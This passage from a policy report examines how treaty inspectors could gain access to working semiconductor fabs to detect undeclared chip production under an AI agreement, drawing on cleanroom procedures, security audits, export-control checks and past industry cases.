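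Intel's staff can gown in under five minutes, according to MobileSyrup, whose own group took noticeably longer. The other times in this table are rough estimates.

| Step | First visit (minutes) | Trained inspector (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check and badge | 15 | 5 |
| Handing over devices and personal items | 10 | 5 |
| Safety and cleanroom training | 60 | 0 |
| Cleaning shoes and gowning | 20 | 10 |
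| Airlock or air shower | 2 | 1 |
| Total before entry | 107 | 21 |
| Taking garments off | 10 | 5 |

Each break adds 16 minutes for a trained inspector: 5 to take the garments off, 10 to put them on and 1 in the airlock. With three breaks, the inspector loses 21 + (3 × 16) + 5 = 74 minutes, or about 15% of an eight-hour day. Walking may take as long again. Fab 52 is more than a mile (1.6 km) across, and NY CREATES forbids people to walk fast in its cleanrooms because fast walking stirs up the air. If a fab makes inspectors use a single distant gowning room, they could spend far more time walking than gowning.

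### Bringing in a camera, a laptop or a seal

Everything an inspector carries has to be clean. Before Intel let Business Insider's camera equipment in, the visitors cleaned every surface with sterilising wipes, including each section of the tripod's legs, both extended and collapsed. Albany uses a mixture of 10% isopropyl alcohol and 90% water for this. Undiluted alcohol can set off the ammonia and carbon monoxide sensors in some of its cleanrooms and force an evacuation.

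Equipment packaging stays outside the cleanroom. MIT.nano's *Equipment Move In and Wipe Down Proceedure* (2022), a set of university rules, bans cardboard, paper, wood and aerosol sprays even from the room where people wipe down equipment. At Texas A&M, users need the facility manager's approval for each item. They unpack it in a corridor, wipe it with alcohol and move it from bench to bench as they gown.

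Wiping doesn't remove dust inside a device. A laptop's fan can blow particles out for as long as it runs, so a sealed, fanless tablet would be better. To test a device, the fab could run it at full load in a small chamber of filtered air and count the particles it gives off, much as researchers have done with people. ASTM refers to a Japanese standard for measuring dust from moving mechanisms, so inspectors would not have to invent a test. Each model would probably need only one test, followed by a quick check of each unit.

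An inspector's handheld reader would be a minor request, but larger instruments are more troublesome. ASTM warns that bringing equipment into a working cleanroom without special care may contaminate products and force the owner to repeat the tests that establish the room's ISO class. For very large items, it recommends building temporary walls around the installation area, so bringing in a cabinet-sized measuring machine would involve construction work.

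Inspectors' equipment needs separate checks for radio interference and static. A device that reads carrier tags may have to transmit radio signals, so the fab would want to test it beside an idle tool first. A plastic case can hold a static charge, which is especially dangerous near photomasks. NY CREATES allows nobody into its photomask area without static protection.

An adhesive seal can give off vapour or leave residue, and cleaning alcohol may smear the markings meant to reveal tampering. A seal stuck to a carrier might also catch on the overhead transport. NY CREATES forbids putting unauthorised items, such as scraps of paper, in the slot for a carrier's electronic tag. Inspectors would need the fab's agreement before adding their own tag.

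The fab would probably worry most about what an inspector's device does. After the costly virus at TSMC in 2018, no fab is likely to let a stranger connect a laptop to its network. NY CREATES requires people to scan all removable storage for viruses at stations outside the gowning rooms, and admits only company-owned computers with up-to-date protection. *Industry Pushes For Fab Tool Security Standards*, an article on the site of the software vendor Cimetrix, explains that an attack on fab equipment could expose customers' chip layouts as well as the fab's own processes. A camera could record both without connecting to anything.

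If the inspectors bring their own equipment, they can be fairly confident in its results, but the fab has to worry about hidden radios and extra memory. Equipment supplied by the fab is already clean and approved, but a cheating fab could make a tag reader show the number that the inspectors expect. A fab camera is safer to rely on than a fab tag reader if an inspector watches someone take each picture and compares it with the scene on the spot.

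With jointly sealed equipment, both sides inspect a device and then lock it away under two seals, one from each side, so that neither can open it alone. Suppose the inspectors bring six identical tag readers. The fab picks three at random to take apart, then draws one of the other three for use. If the inspectors have altered one reader, the fab has a 50% chance of dismantling it, and the inspectors have a one-in-six chance of using it. Altering more readers makes discovery more likely. The chosen reader could then stay inside the cleanroom between visits, so it would not need to be cleaned for each one.

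This works only if the fab can recognise an altered reader when it takes one apart. Someone could hide a change inside a chip, and Ilhan and colleagues found that no single technique reliably detects such tampering. Simple devices with little memory and no spare functions are therefore the best candidates. Joint sealing is probably worthwhile for instruments whose readings the inspectors can't check by eye. For photographs, a fab camera may be enough if an inspector stands next to it and both sides keep a copy.

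### Restricted areas and the reasons for them

Almost every area in a fab has some restriction, but the reasons differ.

| Area | Risk to wafers or masks | Risk to people | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography bays | White light, vapours, knocks | Low in the aisle | Layer order, machine settings |
| Copper areas | Metal reaching transistors | Low in the aisle | Materials and process order |
| Toxic-gas rooms | Low | High | Some materials |
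| Photomask storage | Static, particles | Low | Customers' designs |
| Development lines | As in the main hall | As in the main hall | Future processes |
| Customer-reserved areas | As in the main hall | As in the main hall | Customers' products and methods |
| Control rooms | Usually none | None | Lots, yields, customers |
| Subfab | Indirect, through pumps and pipes | Gas, chemicals, electricity | Number and type of tools |

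**Lithography bays** are lit in yellow because photoresist reacts to other wavelengths, especially blue and ultraviolet. This sensitivity is a reason to keep out torches, camera flashes and bright screens, but not people. The yellow light also makes colours unreliable, which matters in an industry that marks people and equipment by colour. An Intel director told Business Insider that everything that looks pink under the light is really red.

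**Copper areas** exist because copper moves easily through silicon and damages transistors. According to R&D World, fabs add copper wiring after making the transistors and keep the two stages apart to stop copper from spreading to the area where transistors are made. At Fab 52, workers allowed to handle copper wear pink suits.

A fab might argue that inspectors would carry copper into copper-free areas, but *Contamination concerns dull copper's benefits*, an old trade article in Semiconductor Digest, weakens that argument. Sematech, an industry research group, had found that airborne copper caused no measurable problem. The main danger was that a wafer would leave copper on the surface that held it in a tool, and the back of the next wafer would pick it up. The article says that separate gowns, tools and wafer boxes address many of the other contamination routes. Inspectors could visit the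 copper area last, or change their garments between the two areas.

**Toxic-gas rooms** are dangerous, but an inspector could enter with the same training and protective equipment as the employees who change the cylinders. Fabs have detailed rules for these rooms. OSHA's *Semiconductors*, a US workplace-safety page, lists industry guidelines for gas valves, leak-tight piping and a second layer of containment around hazardous gas lines, as well as a fire-protection standard written for fabs. A gas room normally contains no wafers, and a look from the doorway may be enough to confirm that.

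Inspectors allowed into a cleanroom may still have to wait before seeing inside its tools. NY CREATES requires staff to submit a maintenance form five days before working on a tool that contains hazardous materials, unless its safety department has already approved the work as routine. Opening such a tool for an inspector without notice would break this sensible rule.

A gas alarm would also empty the cleanroom, even if it were false. At Albany, people keep their garments on until they reach the assembly point and put them in the laundry when they return, so everyone would need fresh garments to re-enter. An agreement should let inspectors return with the first employees allowed in after the emergency team, and should give inspectors the sensor records afterwards.

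The main reason to restrict **photomask storage** is that the masks hold customers' designs. Static and dirt are also a risk, but the right shoes, gloves and hood deal with most of it. Inspectors would most want to look here for a disguised design, so this room is likely to cause more argument than any other. As a first step, they could count the closed mask boxes and check their numbers against the fab's list without opening any.

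**Development lines** hold the processes that a chipmaker hopes to sell in a few years, and they are also a plausible place for an undeclared run. Engineers there handle unusual lots, change routes and sometimes load tools by hand. NY CREATES requires staff to log any carrier left docked on certain tools, including private ones, in SiView, its manufacturing execution system. Staff must also enter hand-processed lots as though the system had loaded them. These requirements suggest that tools can process lots that are not recorded in the software.

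**Customer-reserved areas** can have their own entrances. One of Albany's cleanrooms has what NY CREATES calls a private entrance for the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron (TEL), with the same gowning sequence as the main one. The building's owner may have promised a customer that no outsider will enter such an area. Better cleanroom garments wouldn't remove that restriction, so the government that signed the inspection agreement would need a law that overrides the contract.

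**Control rooms** are often ordinary offices, so the problem with letting inspectors in is the information on the screens, rather than contamination or danger. Some operations meetings take place inside the cleanroom, though. At its D1X fab in Oregon, Intel holds a daily meeting there where up to 30 people discuss the state of the tools, parts availability and production forecasts.

The **subfab** has looser cleanliness rules than the hall above, but inspectors may still need some protective clothing there. NY CREATES keeps its subfabs at class 1,000 on an older US scale. That class allows ten times as many 0.5 µm particles as the class 100 halls above, but it is still much cleaner than an office.

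A fab could use contamination or safety as a pretext to keep inspectors out, so inspectors should ask who normally enters the room, what they wear and what training they have. If a technician goes in every day in standard garments, contamination is no reason to exclude an equally clean inspector. If employees need breathing apparatus, the fab can offer the inspector the same apparatus and training. A fab that still refuses is probably protecting a secret, which may be legitimate, and the two sides can then discuss confidentiality directly.

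### What inspectors can check without gowning

Some fabs have viewing corridors with windows onto the cleanroom. An inspector there can confirm that a hall is running, see which aisles people are using and watch carriers pass overhead, but the rows of tools block most of the view. The windows are most useful at the start of a visit, when one inspector can keep watch while the others gown, giving the fab less chance to move things unseen.

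Inspectors could learn more about equipment from the subfab, the level below the cleanroom. It usually houses the vacuum pumps and waste-gas treatment that most etching and deposition tools need, as well as the laser for an EUV scanner. Inspectors could follow the pipes from a sample of pumps to the ceiling and check that each leads to a declared tool. This would be a good way to find hidden machines, but not to find undeclared wafer lots processed on declared tools.

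Inspectors who want to track individual lots from outside the cleanroom can probably do so best from the remote operations room. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Intel built a system that let technicians monitor and control factory operations from home, according to IndustryWeek's *A Look at Intel's Approach to Remote Operation*. GlobalFoundries has had a team in Bengaluru since 2015 that provides engineering support and data analysis to its plants on three continents as part of a "virtual fab". A fab that already relies on remote staff cannot easily claim that people can monitor production only from the cleanroom floor.

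An inspector in the operations room could ask where a carrier is, what it holds and where it will go next. But the fab controls the software that provides the answers, so the room is much more useful if a second inspector on the floor can read out the number on a randomly chosen carrier for the first to look up. They would need to use the fab's own phones or radios to talk.

### Managed access and refused doors

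Under managed access, the fab lets inspectors in but limits what they see, following rules both sides agreed on beforehand. Escorts accompany the inspectors along a planned route, but the inspectors can choose some of the stops. The fab may cover screens or turn labels to the wall. It may also put sheets over a new machine, as long as the inspectors can still check the machine's size and position and whether wafer carriers are going into it. Inspectors might pick ten lots and see only those entries in the customer list, with names replaced by codes. The fab reviews photographs for secrets before they leave the building, and both sides seal a copy of any disputed picture until someone they both trust can look at it.

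If the escort refuses to open a door marked as a development line, the inspectors could first propose a smaller intrusion, such as having one inspector look in from the doorway for two minutes after staff have covered the screens. If the fab refuses that too, they could examine the room from outside by comparing its measurements with the floor plan, checking the pumps below and looking for an overhead track entering it. They could also put a joint seal on the door and have someone watch any track or hatch, so that nothing leaves while the two governments negotiate.

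Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that gives less than full access in a challenge inspection must make every reasonable effort to address the inspectors' concern in another way. A fab agreement could adopt this rule, add a deadline of a few hours, and require the fab to write down its reason for refusing before the inspectors suggest a remedy. If no alternative resolves the concern, the inspectors should report the room as unchecked and estimate how many wafers it could hold. One refusal proves little, but it is more suspicious if a fab repeatedly refuses access to the same room and gives a different reason each time.

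### Following the wafers out of the building

All of these arrangements assume that the inspectors know where the fab ends. A case in China shows how a company and a regulator can define that boundary differently. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), an October 2024 report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, described two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that can move wafers between the buildings.

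One SMIC building made advanced chips, including for AI, and was on the US Entity List, which restricts what suppliers may sell to the companies and sites named on it. The neighbouring building officially ran only older processes, so SMIC could import many tools for it that it couldn't import for the first. Patel and colleagues point out that US rules treated the buildings as separate, although they shared one continuous cleanroom and were effectively one fab. SMIC could send wafers from the advanced building to a restricted tool next door and back, without moving the tool. Patel and colleagues base their argument on the layout and SMIC's incentives, not on records of particular wafers crossing.

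The US government has since closed part of this gap. A December 2024 rule (Federal Register, 2024) added a warning sign for suppliers to *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, issued by BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs US export controls. If a bridge, tunnel or other connection joins a customer's building to one that makes advanced chips, BIS treats the two as a single facility under its controls on advanced chipmaking. The supplier or the fab can avoid this only by getting a BIS advisory opinion that the customer's building does not make advanced chips itself.

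That definition is better for an inspector than one based on addresses or company names, but it still depends on a physical link. Patel and colleagues also describe a company that was free to import most Western tools and was building a cleanroom across the street from a restricted chipmaker. A van could move sealed carriers between the two buildings without any physical link.

An AI agreement should therefore define a declared fab by where its wafers can go. The declaration would cover every building that processes or stores unfinished wafers between the first step and the last, and every bridge, tunnel and loading dock on the way. The undeclared run in the example fab fills about 48 carriers. If a bridge moved one carrier a minute, the whole run would reach the next building in about 48 minutes, while a team on its first visit would still be in training. The inspectors could ask the fab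 to stop traffic on the bridge as soon as they reach the gate, or they could send a second team to the other building. A company that wanted to keep that building out of the agreement could remove the bridge's track and let inspectors check the wafers that leave by road.

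## Which outsiders already enter running fabs, and on what terms?

Fabs routinely let outsiders into working cleanrooms. Engineers from the companies that build the tools work there daily, customers send auditors, and government safety inspectors can arrive without warning. In 2025 a French laboratory audited two Chinese fabs, and a French government agency certified the result. A government would therefore be wrong to say that no outsider could safely enter its fabs. But most of these people come because the fab wants something from them, and none of them is looking for wafers that a state has hidden.

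The table gives the usual terms for each group. Fabs rarely publish these terms, so many of the entries on notice and length of stay are estimates.

| Visitor | Sent by | Notice | Stay | Areas reached | May record | If the fab refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service engineer | Toolmaker | Hours to days | Hours to years | Own company's tools | Tool data the fab releases | Tool stays broken |
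| Quality auditor | Customer | Agreed date | Days | Lines for that customer | Notes, approved copies | Fab may lose the order |
| Safety inspector | Fab's own government | Usually none | Hours to days | Wherever there may be a hazard | Photographs, samples, interviews | Inspector gets a warrant |
| Security auditor | Laboratory the fab hires | A month or more | Days | Areas the certificate covers | Confidential report | No certificate |
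| Military assessor | US Defense Department | Arranged | Days | Secure production areas | Official records | No accreditation |
| Export-control officer | Foreign government | Arranged with host state | Hours | Imported equipment | Notes for own government | Fab may lose imports |
| Journalist | News outlet | Months | Hours | Escorted route | What the fab allows | No story |

### The toolmakers' engineers

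Toolmakers' engineers probably spend more time in cleanrooms than any other outsiders. A manufacturer's crew can take months to install a lithography scanner, and large fabs then keep some of its engineers nearby to maintain it. These engineers open the machines, which an inspector would not need to do. A fab that does without them soon suffers, as SMIC did when its own staff had to do the maintenance.

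These engineers have a status that inspectors might want. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Minimum Site Security Requirements* (2023), which European certification agencies use for sites that make secure chips, normally forbids outside companies' staff from working unsupervised in a secure area. It makes an exception for outsiders who work as members of the team and follow the same security rules as employees. A resident inspector could pass the same background checks and training, but could not let the fab's managers decide where to look, so the exception would need rewriting.

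Toolmakers also connect to their machines remotely to read error logs and diagnose faults. The fab usually opens the connection for a particular job and decides what data may leave. A scanner's logs can show how many wafers it has exposed, so a toolmaker that receives them may already have a rough check on part of the fab's output.

*Site Security Target of Hua Hong Semiconductor Limited* (Fei, 2025), which the Chinese chipmaker prepared for a security audit, treats maintenance by outside companies as a security risk. It warns that a contractor may need access to computers that hold sensitive data, and may connect in a way that bypasses the normal protections. Fabs accept this risk because an idle tool costs them money. An inspector with an offline tablet would pose a smaller digital risk, but the fab would get no repairs in exchange for accepting it.

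### Customers and journalists

Companies that buy chips often inspect the production lines that will make them. Samsung has hosted many such inspections while trying to sell its high-bandwidth memory to Nvidia. Nvidia audited the memory at Samsung's Pyeongtaek site in late September 2024, according to Korean press reports cited in TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Scores High in Review, with NVIDIA's HBM3E Qualification Likely* (2025).

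Samsung reportedly passed an on-site inspection by Nvidia that autumn (Tsai and Li, *Samsung's HBM3E reportedly clears Nvidia's on-site inspection; mass production still pending*). Although Samsung wanted to pass and had every reason to help, Nvidia's representatives still visited its packaging plant in Cheonan in early February 2025 and again on 10 March, the second time to audit the packaging process, according to DIGITIMES (2025).

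The visits continued with HBM4, the next generation of memory. Wang, in *Nvidia audits Samsung HBM4 packaging for Rubin GPUs, report says*, described an audit at Cheonan planned for 12 March 2026, days after another visit. DIGITIMES's *AMD, Meta reportedly audit Samsung HBM4 lines* named two more customers that were sending auditors. These accounts rest largely on unnamed industry sources, so the details may be wrong. They do suggest that Samsung knew about the visits in advance, since the press had the date of the March audit beforehand.

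A customer's auditors can ask in detail how the fab controls each step in making their product, which tools it has approved and what it does with wafers that fail. But the fab has to hide other customers' products from them. Customer audits are therefore a poor model for finding undeclared runs, because the auditors are allowed to see only lots they already know about. If a customer had secretly ordered the undeclared chips, its auditors would also have a reason to keep quiet.

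Press visits have tighter terms. The BBC spent months applying to see TSMC's Arizona fab, and TSMC barred blank paper and personal devices, according to DiskMFR's *BBC Probes TSMC U.S. Facility and Hidden Issues*, a repost of the BBC's report. TSMC, like Intel before its Oregon tour, had plenty of time to choose a route and clear it of anything confidential. A tour shows little more than that a fab can put a few untrained people in cleanroom suits and escort them past running tools.

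### Safety inspectors who come unannounced

Outsiders generally enter fabs by invitation, and safety inspectors are the main exception. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) normally inspects without notice. Warning an employer of an inspection without authority is a crime that carries up to six months in prison. Arizona and Oregon, where Intel has large fabs, run their own safety programmes, which by law must be at least as effective as the federal one.

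An OSHA inspector shows credentials at the gate, explains the reason for the visit and then walks through the workplace with representatives of the employer and the workers. The inspector can take photographs and air samples and question workers in private. If the employer refuses entry, OSHA needs a warrant, as the Supreme Court ruled in 1978. OSHA can usually get one without proving that the employer has broken a rule, for example by showing that it chose the site under a neutral inspection plan.

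The law also protects trade secrets while still letting inspectors in. An employer can point out areas that contain trade secrets, and OSHA must label its photographs and samples from those areas as confidential. An official who leaks a trade secret can go to prison. The main international treaty on labour inspection, the International Labour Organization's Convention 81, similarly lets inspectors enter workplaces at any hour without notice and forbids them to reveal manufacturing secrets, even after they leave the job. Japan and South Korea, which have advanced fabs, have ratified it.

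Secure fabs already plan for official and emergency visits. The Joint Interpretation Library tells sites to set out access rights for officials and emergency services, such as firefighters, where these apply. A fab could add treaty inspectors to the same policy, so it could not reasonably claim that its security certificate bars them.

These powers are evidence that fabs can accommodate surprise visits, though a safety inspector still has to gown and can't demand that staff immediately open a tool full of toxic gas. More importantly, safety inspectors work for the fab's own government, which could keep them away or send them to a different building if it were behind an undeclared run.

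### Security audits

The closest match to a treaty inspection comes from the trade in chips for bank cards, passports and SIM cards. Buyers of these chips worry that someone at the fab could steal wafers, copy the design or alter it. Common Criteria, an international standard for testing the security of computer products, therefore covers the places where companies make those products. Under its 2007 guidance, a site can obtain its own certificate, which the makers of many products can rely on until it expires.

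The Hua Hong case shows that such audits can cross borders. The company asked for certification of two fabs in Wuxi, near Shanghai. SERMA, a private French laboratory, did the evaluation, and France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, issued the certificate in November 2025 (ANSSI, 2025). The certified areas include both fabs' cleanrooms, as well as server rooms, a security control room and a warehouse. The audit is valid until 11 December 2027. Under French rules, such results are valid for up to two and a half years after a visit, so the auditors probably went to Wuxi around June 2025.

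ANSSI's *Visite de l'environnement de développement* (2025), a guide to these visits, sets out the procedure. The laboratory first studies the site's documents. It should arrange the visit only once the site has met every other requirement for a pass. It then writes a programme that names the site and, if necessary, the rooms, and submits it for approval at least a month before the visit. An opening meeting fixes the timetable and the list of employees the auditors will meet.

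On site, the auditors interview staff, check records and watch employees demonstrate procedures. They must keep to matters that the Common Criteria evaluation covers. ANSSI officials may attend, but only as observers. If the auditors find that the site breaks a requirement, they record it, and the company proposes a remedy and a deadline. The laboratory then decides what proof it needs, which may be an invoice, a log or another visit.

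If a company cannot fix a weakness in time, and the weakness threatens only the secrecy of a design, the laboratory may close the finding provided that later evaluations give the product no credit for having a secret design. The auditors thus assume the worst about what they could not confirm. Treaty inspectors could likewise assume that a room the fab kept closed was full of undeclared wafers.

The Joint Interpretation Library's rules for ordinary visitors are stricter than a treaty inspector could accept. The site checks each visitor's official photo ID, records the reason for the visit and the times of entry and exit, and provides an escort throughout. It bans unauthorised cameras and sound recorders, and designs the route so that visitors do not accidentally see restricted areas or information. A route designed to hide these would harm an inspection, though the escort and identity check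 would not.

The audits extend to the fabs that would matter most to an AI agreement. By February 2024, ten TSMC fabs held site certificates from BSI, Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, according to TSMC's *An Innovation Pioneer*. They included Fab 18A and Fab 18B, part of the complex in Tainan that makes many of the world's most advanced processors. BSI has also certified older plants, including one belonging to TSMC's Taiwanese rival UMC. A laboratory of the German testing company TÜV evaluated the UMC plant, according to BSI's *United Microelectronics Corporation Headquarters and Fab12A* (2025).

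GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, has renewed the certification that brings auditors into its Dresden fab. The earlier certificate, BSI's *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2024), was issued in March 2024 and ran until May 2026. Its successor, BSI's *GlobalFoundries Fab 1 Dresden* (2026), runs until June 2028. Semiconductor Digest reported that the company spent single-digit millions of euros over two years on its security and computer systems to qualify initially. The Dutch chip company NXP had pushed for the certification. A fab that turned the auditors away would lose the right to make some customers' chips.

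One required practice is close to what an AI agreement needs. Fei describes a "zero balance" policy, under which Hua Hong traces every security-sensitive item individually. At each handover, either an automated system or two employees must confirm the transfer. The policy also covers defective items, which the site must destroy or return to the customer. A fab that did this for all its wafers would have a complete record, including scrap, for inspectors to check.

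But the policy covers only products that a customer has classed as sensitive, and Fei notes that a site may process ordinary products alongside them. The document also lists seven threats: two kinds of burglar, hackers, careless staff, unauthorised staff, employees whom an outsider has bribed or blackmailed, and thieves who attack shipments. The list omits the company's own management, which would be the main suspect in an undeclared run. That omission makes sense for a bank-card chip, because the fab and its customer both want to keep thieves out.

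The audit's standard has a similar weakness. ANSSI certified that the Wuxi fabs have the security features described in a document that Hua Hong's quality department wrote. The fabs also had to meet the Joint Interpretation Library's requirements, so the company could not set itself an easy test. But it chose which areas and activities to put forward, and a government with something to hide would leave out any that might reveal it.

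Security audits offer a model for sharing the work between countries. The Dutch, French, German and Spanish certification authorities have accepted one another's site audits for more than a decade under an informal agreement, according to *What happens to independent site certification with EUCC?* by TrustCB, a certification company. TrustCB says they will keep doing so under the European Union's new cybersecurity scheme, which does not define site certification. But TrustCB sells site certificates, so it has an interest in reassuring customers. If the United States and China could agree on one trusted team, a fab might likewise face one inspection instead of several.

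A report template from the Joint Interpretation Library limits distribution to the site, the laboratories and the certification bodies, on a need-to-know basis. Inspections under an AI agreement would need different rules, because the governments that signed it would want to see at least the findings, including those about their rivals.

### Accreditation for US military chips

The US Defense Department's microelectronics agency, DMEA, checks fabs that make sensitive chips and publishes a list of the "trusted" suppliers it accredits. To be accredited, a fab needs security-cleared facilities and staff, a system for controlling changes and a plan that documents who has custody of the chips at each stage, according to a conference presentation from NDIA (2024), a defence industry association. A fab can accept this military oversight and still serve ordinary customers. One accredited site is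 GlobalFoundries' large commercial fab in Malta, New York, as Evertiq's *US DoD accredits GF's fab in New York* reported.

The programme relies mainly on trusted people. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* compares it with "quantifiable assurance", which uses measurements and would not require cleared staff or classified facilities. The Defense Department had said it could not plan a move to the new approach until someone proved it at least as protective as the old one. The report raised the concern that this set an "insurmountable hurdle". The department updated its policy in *Assured Access to Trusted Microelectronics* (2025), but an AI agreement would face much the same argument. Neither Washington nor Beijing could rely on security clearances issued by the other, so inspectors would need evidence that does not depend on trusting the fab's staff.

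Accreditation could also restrict inspectors. A fab that makes military chips may have wafer lots, records and rooms that no foreigner can legally see. An agreement would have to specify how inspectors can count those wafers without learning what they are. Otherwise the secure area would be the obvious place for an undeclared run, and each government would suspect the other of using it.

### Foreign officials in Chinese fabs

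American officials already have limited access to Chinese factories. When a company exports a controlled machine, BIS can send an officer to confirm that the buyer has it and is using it as promised. In China, these end-use checks need the cooperation of the Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visits under a 2004 understanding. The Chinese government therefore has a say in whether and when an officer arrives.

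For years China could delay checks with few consequences. In October 2022, BIS set a 60-day deadline. If a government prevents a check for that long, BIS can begin putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the much more restrictive Entity List. Checks in China picked up within months, and BIS took several Chinese companies off the Unverified List after completing them. The threat of penalties seems to have secured checks after years of requests had failed, though it worked because Chinese companies still wanted American goods.

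An end-use check is narrow. The officer compares a machine's serial number with the export papers, perhaps looks at what it is doing, and leaves. This would help detect hidden or diverted tools, but not undeclared lots run on declared tools.

Some foreign-owned fabs in China accepted broader terms. According to BIS, a company with validated end-user status could receive approved items under a general authorisation instead of a separate licence. In return, it had to keep records and agree to on-site reviews by US officials. About a year after the programme began in 2007, the US Government Accountability Office recommended suspending it in China because, although companies had agreed to the reviews, the US and Chinese governments had not agreed on how to carry them out.

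Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC held validated end-user (VEU) status for their Chinese plants until the end of 2025. A BIS rule removed the two Korean companies, and Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC's Nanjing fab would lose its status too. The US government then gave Samsung and SK Hynix annual licences to bring in chipmaking equipment during 2026, according to CGTN (2025). Particle.news' *U.S. Issues 2026 Chip-Tool Licenses for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC* reports that TSMC said it had received one for Nanjing. TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025) describes the new system as an annual review. Officials could do much of this review on paper.

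Washington ended the arrangement as a change of export policy and did not accuse the three companies of failing a review. Treaty inspections would need a more secure basis, because if a fab admits inspectors only in exchange for imported tools, the visits can stop when the exporter changes its policy or the fab learns to manage without the tools.

### When TSMC won the right to audit SMIC

The rival chipmakers TSMC and SMIC agreed to a form of verification. TSMC had accused SMIC of stealing its trade secrets and infringing its patents, and in January 2005 SMIC agreed to pay US$175 million to settle (TSMC, 2005). SMIC also promised not to use TSMC's secret information in its more advanced processes (0.13 µm or smaller).

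TSMC and SMIC's *Settlement Agreement* (2005) let TSMC audit copies of specified SMIC documents but gave it no right to enter SMIC's fabs. SMIC had to place the copies with an escrow company, a third party that held them for both sides. From August 2005, TSMC could order an audit at any time. Only TSMC's outside lawyers could carry out the audit, with help from outside consultants who had no past ties to SMIC. They told the escrow company what they wanted to see, and SMIC had no right to object.

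This arrangement solved two problems that fab inspections would also face. TSMC's own engineers never saw SMIC's processes, and SMIC could not delay an audit by arguing over each document. But the auditors could read only what SMIC had deposited with the escrow company, and those files would not reveal whether the fab used a different process from the documented one.

TSMC sued SMIC again in 2006, alleging that it had misappropriated TSMC's secrets and breached their earlier settlement. In 2009 SMIC accepted a court judgment in TSMC's favour as part of a new settlement, according to TSMC (2009). The right to audit documents was evidently not enough to prevent a second dispute, even though a California court could enforce it.

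### What would change if the fab were the suspect

Toolmakers' engineers show that trained outsiders can work safely in a cleanroom, and fabs already operate under safety laws that allow surprise visits. No group combines cleanroom training and the right to visit unannounced with independence from both the fab and its government. An agreement would have to draw on nuclear and chemical inspectors for experience in looking for deliberate deception by a state, and they do not normally work in fabs.

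Common Criteria audits would be the best starting point for on-site inspections, but they would need several changes. The inspectorate, not the fab, would choose and pay the auditors. The audit would cover every wafer in the building, including test wafers and scrap, and would treat the fab's management as a possible attacker. The auditors could not send the fab their route a month ahead, because that would leave ample time to move 48 carriers. Each change removes something that makes today's audits attractive to fabs, so companies that now apply for audits would probably resist the new version.

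Auditors would also have to change how they choose what to check. If they pick 50 lots from the example fab's production list and find perfect records for all of them, they have still learned nothing about the 48 undeclared carriers, because none of those is on the list. Checking 500 lots from the list would not help. To have any chance of finding an undeclared run, they must also start from carriers picked on the factory floor.

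## What could an inspector on the floor actually observe?

An inspector on the cleanroom floor could see which tools a fab has and roughly how busy they are, but not which chips it is making. Walking the floor would be a reasonable way to find hidden machines, but it would be unlikely to reveal an undeclared production run, because the wafers sit in the same closed boxes as all the others. To have a fair chance of finding such a run, inspectors would need to pick hundreds of boxes at random, compare them with the fab's records, and ask the fab to open many of them.

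### The view from the aisle

Most public descriptions of a running fab come from escorted tours and company videos. Business Insider's reporter saw more robots than people in Intel's Oregon fab and could hardly hear anyone over the hum of the tools. In September 2025, Intel took small groups of European journalists into two of its Arizona fabs. According to TechFinitive's *Inside Intel's Fab 52 and the Intel 18A process*, one group spent about five minutes in Fab 42, where they passed many engineers. They then went less than 200 feet (60 metres) into Fab 52, which is more than a mile across. The guide said almost nothing about the machines, and Intel sent the reporter two written warnings not to name any.

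TSMC has published a video of its Arizona fab. The company has about 3,000 people at the site, according to Evertiq's *Inside Fab 21*. PC Gamer's *'What we're building is a city'* describes hundreds of workers in cleanroom suits. The 3,000 include support staff, and a fab runs day and night, so only a fraction of them are on the floor at any one time.

Evertiq also reports about 700 carriers, which looks too low for the whole fab. A broadcast transcribed in GoTranscript's *TSMC Expands Advanced Chip Manufacturing in Arizona (Full Transcript)* put the first Arizona fab on track for at least 20,000 wafers a month. If each wafer stays for three months, the fab holds 60,000 wafers, enough to fill 2,400 carriers. The 700 may count only moving carriers, since Tom's Hardware's *TSMC gives an ultra-rare video look inside its fabs* describes hundreds of carriers in motion. In that case, an inspector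 looking up at the tracks would see less than a third of the carriers. The rest would be in storage or docked at tools.

Nobody could keep track of the moving vehicles by eye. In Oregon, Intel runs 1,700 of them on more than 27 miles (43 km) of track, according to Intel's *Global Manufacturing*. MobileSyrup's reporter described similar vehicles in Arizona as slightly larger than a carry-on suitcase, and saw them rush towards each other at junctions until one slowed at the last second to let the other pass.

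An inspector would learn little more by looking at the tools. Intel's *How a Semiconductor Factory Works* lists 1,200 of them in a typical fab, along with 1,500 pieces of utility equipment. Even technicians can't look inside a tool while it is running, according to Intel (2025), which used virtual-reality headsets to show guests at a trade event the inside of its machines.

### What is visible, and with whose help

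| Plain to the eye | Visible with the fab's help | Not visible on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| Number, type and position of tools | Which lot a carrier holds | Which chip design a layer belongs to |
| New or missing tools | What the screens display | How many good chips a wafer will yield |
| Busy or idle load ports | Which photomask is in a box | Whether the software's labels are true |
| Tracks that lead out of the hall | Wafers in an opened carrier | |
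| Rooms missing from the plan | | |

Large tools are the easiest things to check. An EUV scanner can measure about 10 by 5 by 4 metres and weigh 150 tonnes. Intel told MobileSyrup that it takes 14 weeks to get one from delivery into production, so a fab could not quietly add one in a short time. A specialist may recognise the model, as the Tom's Hardware reporter tentatively did from TSMC's video. But TSMC customises some of the internal parts, which may affect how many wafers the scanner can process.

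Smaller tools come and go more often. Windows Central's *Inside Intel’s Fab 52* reports that Intel considers every day which tools to replace or upgrade, so a tool missing from last year's plan is not suspicious in itself. The fab would need to give inspectors a dated list of changes, and they would look for tools that appear on neither the plan nor the list. At one minute per tool, one inspector would need 20 hours, or about three working days, to check all 1,200.

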